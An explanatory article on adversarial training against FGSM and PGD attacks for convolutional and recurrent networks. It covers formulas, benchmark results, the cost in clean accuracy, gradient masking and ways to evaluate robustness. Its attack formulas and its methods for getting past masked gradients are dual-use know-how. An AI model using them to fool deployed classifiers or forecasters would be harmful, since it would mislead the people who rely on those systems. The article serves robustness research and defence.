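# Adversarial training of convolutional and recurrent networks against FGSM and PGD attacks: results and the cost in clean accuracy

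## What FGSM, PGD and adversarial training are

Adversarial training is a method of making neural networks harder to fool. During training, an attack slightly alters each input to raise the network's error, and the network learns from the altered input with its correct label. The two most widely used attacks for this are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which alters the input in a single step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps. Adversarial training usually improves a network's accuracy on attacked inputs, but its effect on ordinary inputs depends on the task. Image classifiers usually get worse, while recurrent networks for text have often improved.

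FGSM and PGD use the same gradient computation as ordinary training. A network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. A loss function compares that output with the correct answer and gives a number that is higher for worse answers. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how much the loss would change for a tiny change in each weight, and training moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation can compute the gradient for each input value just as easily. FGSM and PGD hold the weights fixed and move the input in the direction that raises the loss.

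### Convolutional and recurrent networks

A convolutional network suits data laid out on a grid, especially images. Its convolutional layers slide small windows of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies a filter's weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products, which produces a map of where a pattern, such as an edge, occurs. The layer uses the same filter at every position, so it needs few weights and can detect a pattern anywhere in the image. Pooling layers then shrink the maps, often by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, and later layers combine simple patterns into larger ones. The last layer computes a score for each class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. A small example is the digit classifier in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and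 colleagues, 2017), which has two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, each followed by a pooling layer, and then a fully connected layer of 1,024 units.

A recurrent network handles sequences such as sentences, recordings or hourly measurements. It takes in one element at a time and carries a set of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. In the simplest version, the new state is tanh(a·xₜ + w·hₜ₋₁ + b), where xₜ is the current element, hₜ₋₁ is the previous state, and the weights a, w and b are the same at every step. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a memory cell with gates that control what enters the memory, what stays there and what passes on. The standard way to apply backpropagation to a recurrent network is to unfold its loop into one long network with a copy of the layer for every time step. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used this method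 for attacks in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. The gradient reaches each element of the sequence, so an attacker can compute how a change at the tenth step affects the output at the fiftieth.

### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network give a wrong answer. The change must be small because a large one could change the correct answer, so researchers set a limit on its size, called the perturbation budget, ε. In most image experiments, the attacker may change every pixel, but no pixel value by more than ε. This is a limit on the L-infinity norm of the change. Some experiments instead limit the L2 norm, which is the straight-line length of the whole change.

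The budgets have become conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, fixed 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs, usually in a thousand classes). The denominator is 255 because computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets a value of 120 become anything from 112 to 128, which a person would hardly notice. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the usual budget is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This much larger budget is defensible because the digits are almost pure black and white, so ink remains distinguishable from paper. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 on this scale can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier could get right.

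The size of a perturbation with a given ε depends on the scale of the input. For the same perturbation, Mądry and colleagues write 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, while others write 8/255 or 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1. An ε of 0.15 on a standardised sensor reading is not comparable to an ε of 0.15 on a pixel.

### FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM with this formula:

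x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y the correct label, θ the weights, L the loss and ∇ₓ L the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient value, +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Computing the change takes one backward pass through the network.

A single-layer classifier shows how small changes to many pixels can add up to a wrong prediction. For an image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, the classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products to get a score s, and converts the score into the probability of the correct class with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). In this example, every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and the clean image has a score of 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. FGSM with ε = 0.1 darkens each pixel that has a positive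 weight by 0.1 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so all 784 together lower it by 3.92. The score falls to −1.92 and the probability to 0.13, so the classifier now gets the image wrong.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically shifts by 0.1 × 0.05 × √784, or about 0.14. The probability stays between roughly 0.87 and 0.89. The attack shifts the score √784 = 28 times as much as the noise does, and this factor grows with the number of input values, so large images are no safer than small ones. In the general form that Goodfellow and colleagues give, an attacker facing n weights of average size m can shift the score by εmn without changing any pixel by more than ε.

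Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a single-layer classifier that separated threes from sevens in MNIST. Its error was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on FGSM digits with ε = 0.25. FGSM is exact for such a model, meaning that no other change within the same budget increases the loss more. In a deep network it is an approximation, because the gradient at the original image describes the loss only near that image. They argued that the approximation is often good because common building blocks, such as LSTMs, are designed to behave nearly linearly so that they are easier to train.

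### PGD

Where the loss surface curves, one large step can land in a poor place. PGD takes a small step, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. The symbol Π stands for the projection, which brings the result back inside the budget. For the L-infinity norm this is simple clipping: any value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the nearest permitted value. (A similar clip keeps pixels within the range that an image can have.)

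Suppose PGD attacks a pixel whose original value is 120, using the budget of 8 and step of 2 that Mądry and colleagues used for training on CIFAR-10. If the attack begins at 125 and the gradient is positive, the pixel moves to 127. The next step would take it to 129, which is outside the budget, so the projection sets it to 128. It stays there as long as the gradient remains positive. If changes to other pixels turn the gradient negative, it moves back to 126. FGSM cannot make this correction because it takes only one step.

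The step size and the number of steps are chosen together, because steps that are too few or too short never reach the edge of the budget. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against 7 steps of 2, and their MNIST network against 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. PGD commonly begins at a random point inside the budget, which is why the example starts at 125 rather than 120. An attacker can run it several times from different points and keep the result that raises the loss most. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on single images. The runs ended at points far apart but with nearly the same loss, and none reached a much higher loss than the rest. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks but badly for many later ones.

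### Training on attacked inputs

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as one expression:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the budget allows, and E is the average over the data. The attacker looks for the change δ in S that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), and the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss small (the outer minimum). FGSM and PGD are approximate ways to solve the inner maximization.

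For the single-layer classifier, the inner part has an exact solution. The attack always lowers the score of the correct class by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 3.92 in the example. Training on attacked inputs is therefore the same as ordinary training with this penalty subtracted from every correct-class score. The classifier can respond by raising its scores on the training images well above the penalty, or by shrinking weights that add more to the penalty than to the score. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the penalty fades once the model is confident enough, but that a model which already fits its training data poorly will fit it worse.

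Each step of adversarial training begins by running the attack on a batch of examples against the network's current weights. The loss function then compares the network's outputs on the altered inputs with the original, correct labels, and backpropagation computes the gradient used to update the weights. The altered inputs are then discarded, because the next update needs new ones. A seven-step attack adds seven gradient computations to each update, which is the method's main practical drawback.

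The weight update treats the altered input as fixed, ignoring that a change in the weights would also change the attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum of the loss. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues used the shortcut anyway and saw the loss on attacked training examples fall steadily.

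Experiments differ in whether they also train on clean inputs. Mądry and colleagues trained only on altered inputs, while Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each clean input and the loss on its FGSM version. This matters when comparing drops in clean accuracy, because only the second method directly trains the network to classify clean inputs correctly.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the strength of the attack

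Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. The budget includes leaving the input unaltered, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. An input classified correctly under FGSM may still be misclassified under PGD, so the result is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps, all at the same perturbation budget. Their PGD-trained MNIST network scored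 95.6% against FGSM and 89.3% against 100 steps of PGD with 20 random starts.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the changes the attacker is permitted to make. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients from them, while a black-box attacker has neither. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 50.0% on 7-step PGD examples built on the network itself, and 64.2% when the examples were built on a separately trained copy. Examples built on a copy with ordinary training lowered its accuracy only to 86.0%, from 87.3% on clean images. The permitted changes and the attacker's knowledge together make up the threat model, and a robust accuracy is close to meaningless unless the threat model and the attack are stated with it.

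PGD can make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced this partly to the fixed step size, which is rarely right for every network, and partly to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant causes this without changing its decisions. On one CIFAR-10 network, the gradient had vanished for almost every pixel value, and dividing the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective. This is a case of gradient masking, in which gradients stop being useful to the attacker although inputs that fool the network still exist.

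AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and, when progress stalls, halve it and return to the best point so far. One of these raises the cross-entropy loss. The other reduces the gap between the correct class's score and a wrong class's, divided by a measure of the spread among the top scores so that rescaling the scores has no effect. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

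Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defence papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Another CIFAR-10 network fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, and the choice of loss explains nearly all of that drop. PGD with the cross-entropy loss left its accuracy at 69.62%, while PGD with the rescaled gap reduced it to 29.73%.

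AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. For one network in the leaderboard, Croce and colleagues cut robust accuracy from AutoAttack's 18.50% to 7.40% by restarting Square Attack 30 times. They added a warning for cases where Square Attack finds noticeably more errors than the gradient-based attacks, a common sign of gradient masking. RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack, remains the most widely used benchmark according to *VanillaBench* (2026), though some researchers doubt that any fixed set of attacks is enough. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites a newer attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. An AutoAttack figure is probably close to the true robust accuracy for image classifiers trained with ordinary PGD, but it is less trustworthy for more unusual defences.

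### Text, speech and sensor readings

Papernot and colleagues observe that FGSM applies to a recurrent network if the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous numbers. Words are discrete, so an attacker can't change one by a tiny amount, but can replace whole words instead. Papernot and colleagues used gradients to choose the replacements, and by changing about 9 words in reviews that averaged 71, they made an LSTM misclassify every film review in its training set.

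Adversarial training of text classifiers has mostly gone another way. Such a network begins by converting each word into a list of numbers, its word vector, and these can shift by any amount. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, joined the vectors of a text into one long list s and added the change

r = −ε · g / ‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s; θ)

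Miyato and colleagues take a single gradient step, as FGSM does, but limit the L2 length of the whole change. FGSM's sign function moves every number equally far, whereas their formula puts most of the change where the network is most sensitive. They normalised the word vectors first, because training could otherwise make the perturbation harmless by making the vectors very long. Their training loss was the sum of the clean and adversarial losses. The altered vectors correspond to no actual words, and an outside attacker would not normally have access to them, so they offered the method only as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary text. The relevant measure is therefore test error, the share of unaltered texts that the classifier gets wrong.

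Speech recognisers usually work on a table of features showing how much energy each frequency band holds at each moment. Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020), in *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, applied FGSM to these features. Because the output is a sentence, they summed the loss over a run of its words, or over several overlapping runs, before taking the sign of the gradient. They computed the loss against the model's own transcript of the clean recording instead of the true one to guard against label leaking, in which a network trained on FGSM examples learns to recover the correct label from the pattern of the perturbation. Their training also combined clean and adversarial losses. The attack is artificial in one respect, because converting sound to features loses information and an altered table cannot be turned back into exactly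 the matching sound.

The standard measure for speech recognition is the word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and added words in the transcript divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. Kürzinger and colleagues had a computer voice speak the nine-word sentence "Anie gave Christina a present and it was beautiful". The unattacked recogniser got one word wrong, "any" for "Anie", which is a WER of 11.1%. After an attack aimed at a few words near the start, it produced "any game christian out priasant and it was beautiful", which has five wrong words and a WER of 55.6%.

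Sensor readings are the easiest sequences to attack because they are already continuous numbers. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) used PGD to alter the wind speeds from which a network forecasts the output of wind farms. They chose a perturbation budget of 0.15 in standardised units, about 0.5 metres per second, so that the change in wind should never alter a real turbine's output by more than 10% of its rated power. This limit serves the same purpose as requiring an altered image to keep its label. They left out the random start, which had made no significant difference in preliminary tests, and used only altered inputs for adversarial training.

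A forecast is a number, so there is no share of correct answers to count. Heinrich and colleagues measured the root mean square error (RMSE) instead:

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² )

where ŷᵢ is the forecast for hour i, yᵢ the measured output and n the number of hours. They give it as a percentage of installed capacity, the most that the turbines could produce. Squaring makes large misses count for more. A forecast that is off by 5% of capacity in each of four hours has an RMSE of 5%. One that is perfect for three hours and off by 20% in the fourth has the same average miss but an RMSE of 10%.

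## FGSM training on MNIST and ImageNet, 2014 to 2017

Adversarial training is slightly older than FGSM. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced some of them with new ones, and mixed them into the training data. A small network without convolutions reached a test error below 1.2% on MNIST this way. But each example required a slow optimisation, which made the method hard to try at a larger scale. FGSM was fast enough for Goodfellow and colleagues to generate new examples at every update.

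### The MNIST experiments of 2014

Written out, their half-clean, half-FGSM training loss was:

Loss = 0.5 · L(θ, x, y) + 0.5 · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)), y)

They chose equal weights as a first guess, which worked well enough that they did not try others. The network was a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums (Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues, *Maxout Networks*, 2013). It was fully connected, with no convolutional layers, so every unit in its first layer took in the whole image. It used dropout, which switches off random units during training to limit overfitting.

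Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 lowered the clean error from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten digits in a test set of 10,000. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged each layer from 240 units to 1,600. Training normally ends when the error on a held-out validation set stops improving, but they used the error on FGSM versions of the validation images instead, because it was still improving after the clean error had gone flat. Four of five runs with different random seeds ended at 0.77% and one at 0.83%, an average of 0.782%. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and reached only 1.14%. That gap of about 36 digits is better evidence of a benefit than the original ten.

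Adversarial training reduced error on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9%. The trained network still gave its wrong answers on attacked digits an average probability of 81.4%.

Two control networks instead trained on images with random noise added. For one, the noise moved every pixel up or down by ε at random. For the other, it shifted each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε. Their error on FGSM examples was 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as with no defence. Random changes mostly cancel out, so training on them gave little protection against the attack.

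FGSM examples computed on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, slightly more than the 17.9% for examples computed on the adversarially trained network itself. This result looks more important now than it did then, because an attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it.

In the 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues also tested FGSM on a convolutional maxout network for CIFAR-10. With ε = 0.1, the network's error was 87.15%, on preprocessed images whose scale differs from the usual 0 to 1. They do not report training this network on adversarial examples, so their well-known gain in clean accuracy comes entirely from fully connected networks.

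### Logistic regression and the L1 penalty

Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as a regulariser, a method that limits overfitting. They compared it with the L1 penalty, a standard regulariser that adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss. For logistic regression, the single-layer classifier introduced earlier, the comparison is exact.

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier give the probability σ(w·x + b) to the class +1, where σ is the logistic function. The cross-entropy loss is then

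ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ)

The quantity y(w·x + b) is the score of the correct class, and it is positive when the classifier is right. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is w multiplied by −y and by a positive number. Its sign is therefore −y · sign(w), and FGSM gives

x_adv = x − εy · sign(w)

Putting x_adv into the score of the correct class gives y(w·x + b) − εy² · (w·sign(w)). Since y² = 1 and w·sign(w) is the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁, the adversarial loss is

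ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

The formula in the 2014 paper also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is right only for y = +1. For y = −1, it would reward large weights. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015), Ruitong Huang and colleagues derived the form that holds for both labels.

An ordinary L1 penalty instead gives the loss ζ(−y(w·x + b)) + λ‖w‖₁, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is outside ζ, so raising the clean score does not reduce it. In the earlier example with 784 weights of size 0.05, ε‖w‖₁ is 3.92. With a clean score of 2, the adversarial loss is log(1 + e^1.92), or about 2.06. If training raised the score to 10 without changing ‖w‖₁, the adversarial loss would fall to about 0.002, but an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 would still add 3.92.

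An L1 penalty always stops the weights from growing without limit. Huang and colleagues proved that adversarial logistic regression on separable data does so when the perturbation budget is large enough to make the two classes overlap, and for that reason called adversarial training a weaker form of regularisation.

On MNIST, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025 kept training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but did not improve test error. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the L1 penalty overestimates the damage an attacker can do, especially with many classes, because a single perturbation usually can't work against every class's weights at once.

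### Early results on convolutional networks

Papers from 2015 applied similar training to convolutional networks and reported different effects on clean accuracy. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) reports that training only on one-step sign perturbations raised clean accuracy from 99.09% to 99.33% on MNIST and from 90.79% to 91.36% on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues found that Goodfellow's method raised clean accuracy from 99.22% to 99.37% on MNIST but lowered it from 88.1% to 85.6% on CIFAR-10. The method also raised CIFAR-10 accuracy against a one-step attack with an L2 budget of 0.5 from 48.0% to 74.5%.

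*DeepFool* (2015) reported much larger losses in clean accuracy after training finished networks for five more epochs on FGSM examples alone. Clean error rose from 1% to 4.4% for a convolutional network on MNIST, and from 11.5% to 21.2% for one on CIFAR-10. *DeepFool* attributes this to FGSM perturbations that were far larger than needed to fool the network, some of which may even have changed the digit shown. That seems plausible, though the lack of clean images in the extra training may also have contributed.

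### Inception v3 on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took the method to ImageNet and to Inception v3, a large convolutional network. They used 50 machines, each handling batches of 32 images. In every batch they replaced 16 images with adversarial versions and left the other 16 clean, with this loss:

Loss = (Σ L over clean images + 0.3 · Σ L over adversarial images) / (16 + 0.3 · 16)

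The adversarial images carried about 23% of the weight in the training loss. Inception v3 uses batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs using batch statistics, and Kurakin and colleagues found it important to keep clean and adversarial images in the same batch. A network trained with one fixed ε became robust only at that value, so they drew a new ε for each image, between 0 and 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, with small values more likely.

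Their main training attack was a variant of FGSM. It takes one step towards the class that the network considers least likely, y_LL, instead of a step away from the correct class:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y_LL))

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced an iterated version of FGSM, because simply raising the loss on ImageNet often produces uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog.

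The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, with ε = 16 for every attack.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterated steps towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Iterated FGSM | 25.9% | 23.2% |

(The iterated results come from a slightly earlier point in training, when clean accuracy was 78.3% and 77.4%.)

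Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy against one-step attacks, and the gain extended to FGSM even when training used a different attack. In a shorter comparison run, training on the least-likely-class attack raised accuracy against FGSM at ε = 16 from 36.7% to 72.2%. Training on random noise lowered it to about 32%, so noise was no more useful here than on MNIST. Adversarial training was nearly useless against iterated attacks, and accuracy under iterated FGSM was lower than with ordinary training. When Kurakin and colleagues trained on iterated examples, they gained no robustness and lost significant clean accuracy. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

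The loss of 0.8 points in clean accuracy depended on the share of adversarial images in each batch. With 4 adversarial images in a batch of 32, clean accuracy was 78.3%, against 78.2% for the baseline in that comparison, and accuracy against one-step attacks at ε = 16 rose from 29.7% to 65.8%. With 16 adversarial images, clean accuracy was 77.6% and accuracy under attack was 75.4%. Replacing the whole batch lowered clean accuracy by another 1.3 points, with almost no gain in accuracy under attack. A deeper network, with two extra blocks of layers, lost only 0.6 points of clean accuracy, from 78.7% to 78.1%. Kurakin and colleagues suspected that adversarial training acts as regularisation, which helps on small datasets, where networks overfit, but hurts on ImageNet, where they already have trouble fitting the training images.

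"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" was still optimistic about defending against attackers without access to the network. Of the iterated least-likely-class examples that fooled one copy of Inception v3, only 13% also fooled a second copy, compared with 56% for FGSM. Adversarial training seemed to stop the attacks that transferred well and to fail against those that transferred badly.

### Label leaking

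When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on ordinary FGSM examples, it unexpectedly classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. It classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 87.0% of FGSM images at ε = 16 and 88.7% at ε = 8.

They attributed this to the correct label, which FGSM uses to compute the perturbation. In the logistic regression above, the perturbation is −ε · sign(w) for every image of one class and +ε · sign(w) for every image of the other, so a model that recognises the pattern can identify the class from the perturbation alone. A deep network's perturbations vary more, but a single step still produces a fairly regular pattern. Kurakin and colleagues counted a label as leaked if the network correctly classified an example built with the true label but misclassified a corresponding one built without it. By this definition, 79 of 10,000 labels leaked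 in the MNIST network of 2014 at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more than 79 errors.

Label leaking can be avoided by keeping the true label out of the attack. For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommended replacing it with the network's predicted class. This worked poorly for training, where a network trained on such examples scored only 40.0% against FGSM at ε = 16, compared with 36.7% without adversarial training. For training, they preferred attacks that step towards the least likely class or a random one. Leaking also disappeared with iterated attacks, presumably because their perturbations are less predictable.

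Reading the label from the perturbation may not fully explain why attacked accuracy can exceed clean accuracy. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports this effect even when the attack never used the true label. It also reports that, for some small perturbation budgets, the loss gradients at a clean image and at its adversarial version became slightly negatively correlated. A step along the clean gradient could then lower the loss instead of raising it, which would explain part of the effect.

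### Gradient masking

The term gradient masking comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). The attack in that paper gets around masked gradients by querying the target network, training a substitute on the network's outputs, and computing FGSM examples on the substitute. Against an MNIST network trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15, a direct attack with ε = 0.3 succeeded 10.12% of the time, while an attack through the substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time. When training also used ε = 0.3, the rates were 0.91% and 1.31%, which suggested that training with a larger ε solved the problem.

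FGSM training did not solve the problem of robustness on ImageNet. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined the Inception v3 from the 2016 experiments and an adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, a larger convolutional network. They pointed out that a network can reach a low loss on one-step examples without becoming robust. Its loss surface can instead curve sharply near each training image, so that the gradient there points in an unhelpful direction. The single step then produces a harmless input, while other inputs within the budget still have a high loss. Training does not favour real robustness over this outcome, because the training loss is low in both cases.

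Their measurements fit this account. The one-step attack achieved on average 19% of the loss that an iterated attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), so they had not vanished, as they do when a network is extremely confident, but they were less useful for finding perturbations that raise the loss. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks, which shows that the attack itself had got worse and the network had not just become used to a particular kind of perturbation. They gave an ordinary Inception v4 an error of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3.

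The attacker can get around the curved region by first taking a small random step:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x′, y))

Tramèr and colleagues set α to half of ε, so the total change stays within the budget, and the attack still needs only one gradient. On ImageNet they used the version that steps towards the least likely class. With ε = 16/256, it raised the adversarially trained Inception v3's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so for this network a random direction was a better first step than its own gradient.

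Transferred examples exposed the same weakness. The adversarially trained Inception v3 had an error of 36.3% on one-step examples built on Inception v4, compared with 26.6% on those built on itself. The optimism about withstanding black-box attacks had been based on the misleading 26.6% figure.

### Training on other networks' adversarial examples

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy. The perturbations for each batch come from either the network being trained or one of several fixed networks that were trained earlier. Training can't make a fixed network's gradients worse, so it pushes the network more strongly toward robustness. The table gives error rates in percent, with ε = 16/256 for the attacks. The last column gives the highest error rate among 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training.

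| Network and training | Clean | One step | Random, then one step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 80.0 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0 | 26.6 | 64.8 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3, ensemble | 23.6 | 30.0 | similar to adversarial | 34.0 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8 | 21.4 | 37.5 | 34.5 |
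| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2 | 26.0 | similar to adversarial | 27.0 |

Ensemble training reduced the error from transferred attacks but raised clean error by 0.6 to 1.6 points compared with ordinary training. It did not help against an attacker who had the weights and used either iterated steps or the random first step. Its best public result was also against attackers without the weights. In the first round of a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, the Inception ResNet v2 trained this way came first among 70 defences, with 95.3% accuracy on images that the organisers had chosen to be easy.

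Convolutional networks on MNIST behaved in much the same way. Tramèr and colleagues trained them with FGSM at ε = 0.3, using the predicted class to avoid label leaking. One network had an error of 1.0% on clean images, 3.7% against FGSM, 17.1% against FGSM with a random first step, and 29.3% on adversarial examples made using another network. An exception was a network that randomly dropped input pixels during training. Its error was 11.6% against FGSM and 11.1% with the random step, perhaps because the missing pixels made the training perturbations more varied. The same architecture trained without dropping pixels had errors of 4.3% and 40.6%.

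A convolutional network trained on the randomised attack for 100 passes through MNIST was also vulnerable to PGD. It classified more than 90% of the training attack's examples correctly, but only 18.0% of those made with 20 steps of PGD.

### Testing with the training attack

Most of the impressive results from these years come from testing a network against the attack it trained on, or a similar one. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues did not test the network behind the 17.9% error from 2014 with an iterated attack. The figure shows that training made FGSM much less effective, but not how many inputs within the same perturbation limit could still fool the network.

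*DeepFool* had already shown in 2015 that a network's measured robustness can depend on the attack used to test it. The paper introduced an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools a network. After extra training on FGSM examples, a CIFAR-10 network looked considerably more robust when tested with FGSM than with DeepFool. Testing with DeepFool also revealed an initial drop in robustness that FGSM missed.

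Later work turned such discrepancies into routine checks. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists two signs of healthy gradients: iterated attacks beat one-step attacks, and attacks that use gradients beat attacks that don't. These checks are useful but not sufficient. Kurakin and colleagues' network would have passed the first one easily, since iterated attacks reduced its accuracy to 1.5%, but its gradients were still misleading. The transferred examples and the random first step revealed this. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats FGSM results as useful only as a possible sign of gradient masking.

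Tramèr and colleagues found that more than 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST digit are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 therefore removes most of a perturbation of up to 0.3. With rounded inputs, an ordinary convolutional network had at most 11.4% error against iterated FGSM without adversarial training. Photographs have no comparable shortcut, so a robust digit classifier is weak evidence that the same adversarial training will work on ImageNet.

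FGSM training also leads to gradient masking on CIFAR-10, as *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) later confirmed. By then, Mądry and colleagues had recommended training large networks against the strongest available attack, and had done so with PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The computation required for multi-step attacks delayed PGD training on ImageNet. The first PGD training at that scale, in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), used the same Inception v3 and 53 machines.

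## PGD training on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues got training on iterated attacks to work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, after Kurakin and colleagues had failed to do so on ImageNet, a larger dataset. They attributed their success to using an attack that comes close to the worst case and networks much larger than ordinary classification needs.

### Why PGD was the training attack

A low loss on attacked training images shows robustness only if the attack finds nearly the worst perturbation in the budget. This seems very difficult for a deep network, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget and a gradient-based attack climbs whichever peak is near its starting point.

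Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on single images, and the runs all reached about the same loss, which suggests that the search for a worst-case perturbation is easier than it looks. The loss typically rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps. This held for ordinary and PGD-trained networks, though the final losses were much lower on the PGD-trained ones. The peaks that the runs reached were about as far apart as two random points in the perturbation budget. Along a straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

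If nearly all local maxima of the loss are about equally high, a single run of PGD is a fair substitute for finding the true maximum. This is why Mądry and colleagues ran the attack only once each time an image came up in training. Each run began from a new random start, so the network still trained on many different perturbations of the same image.

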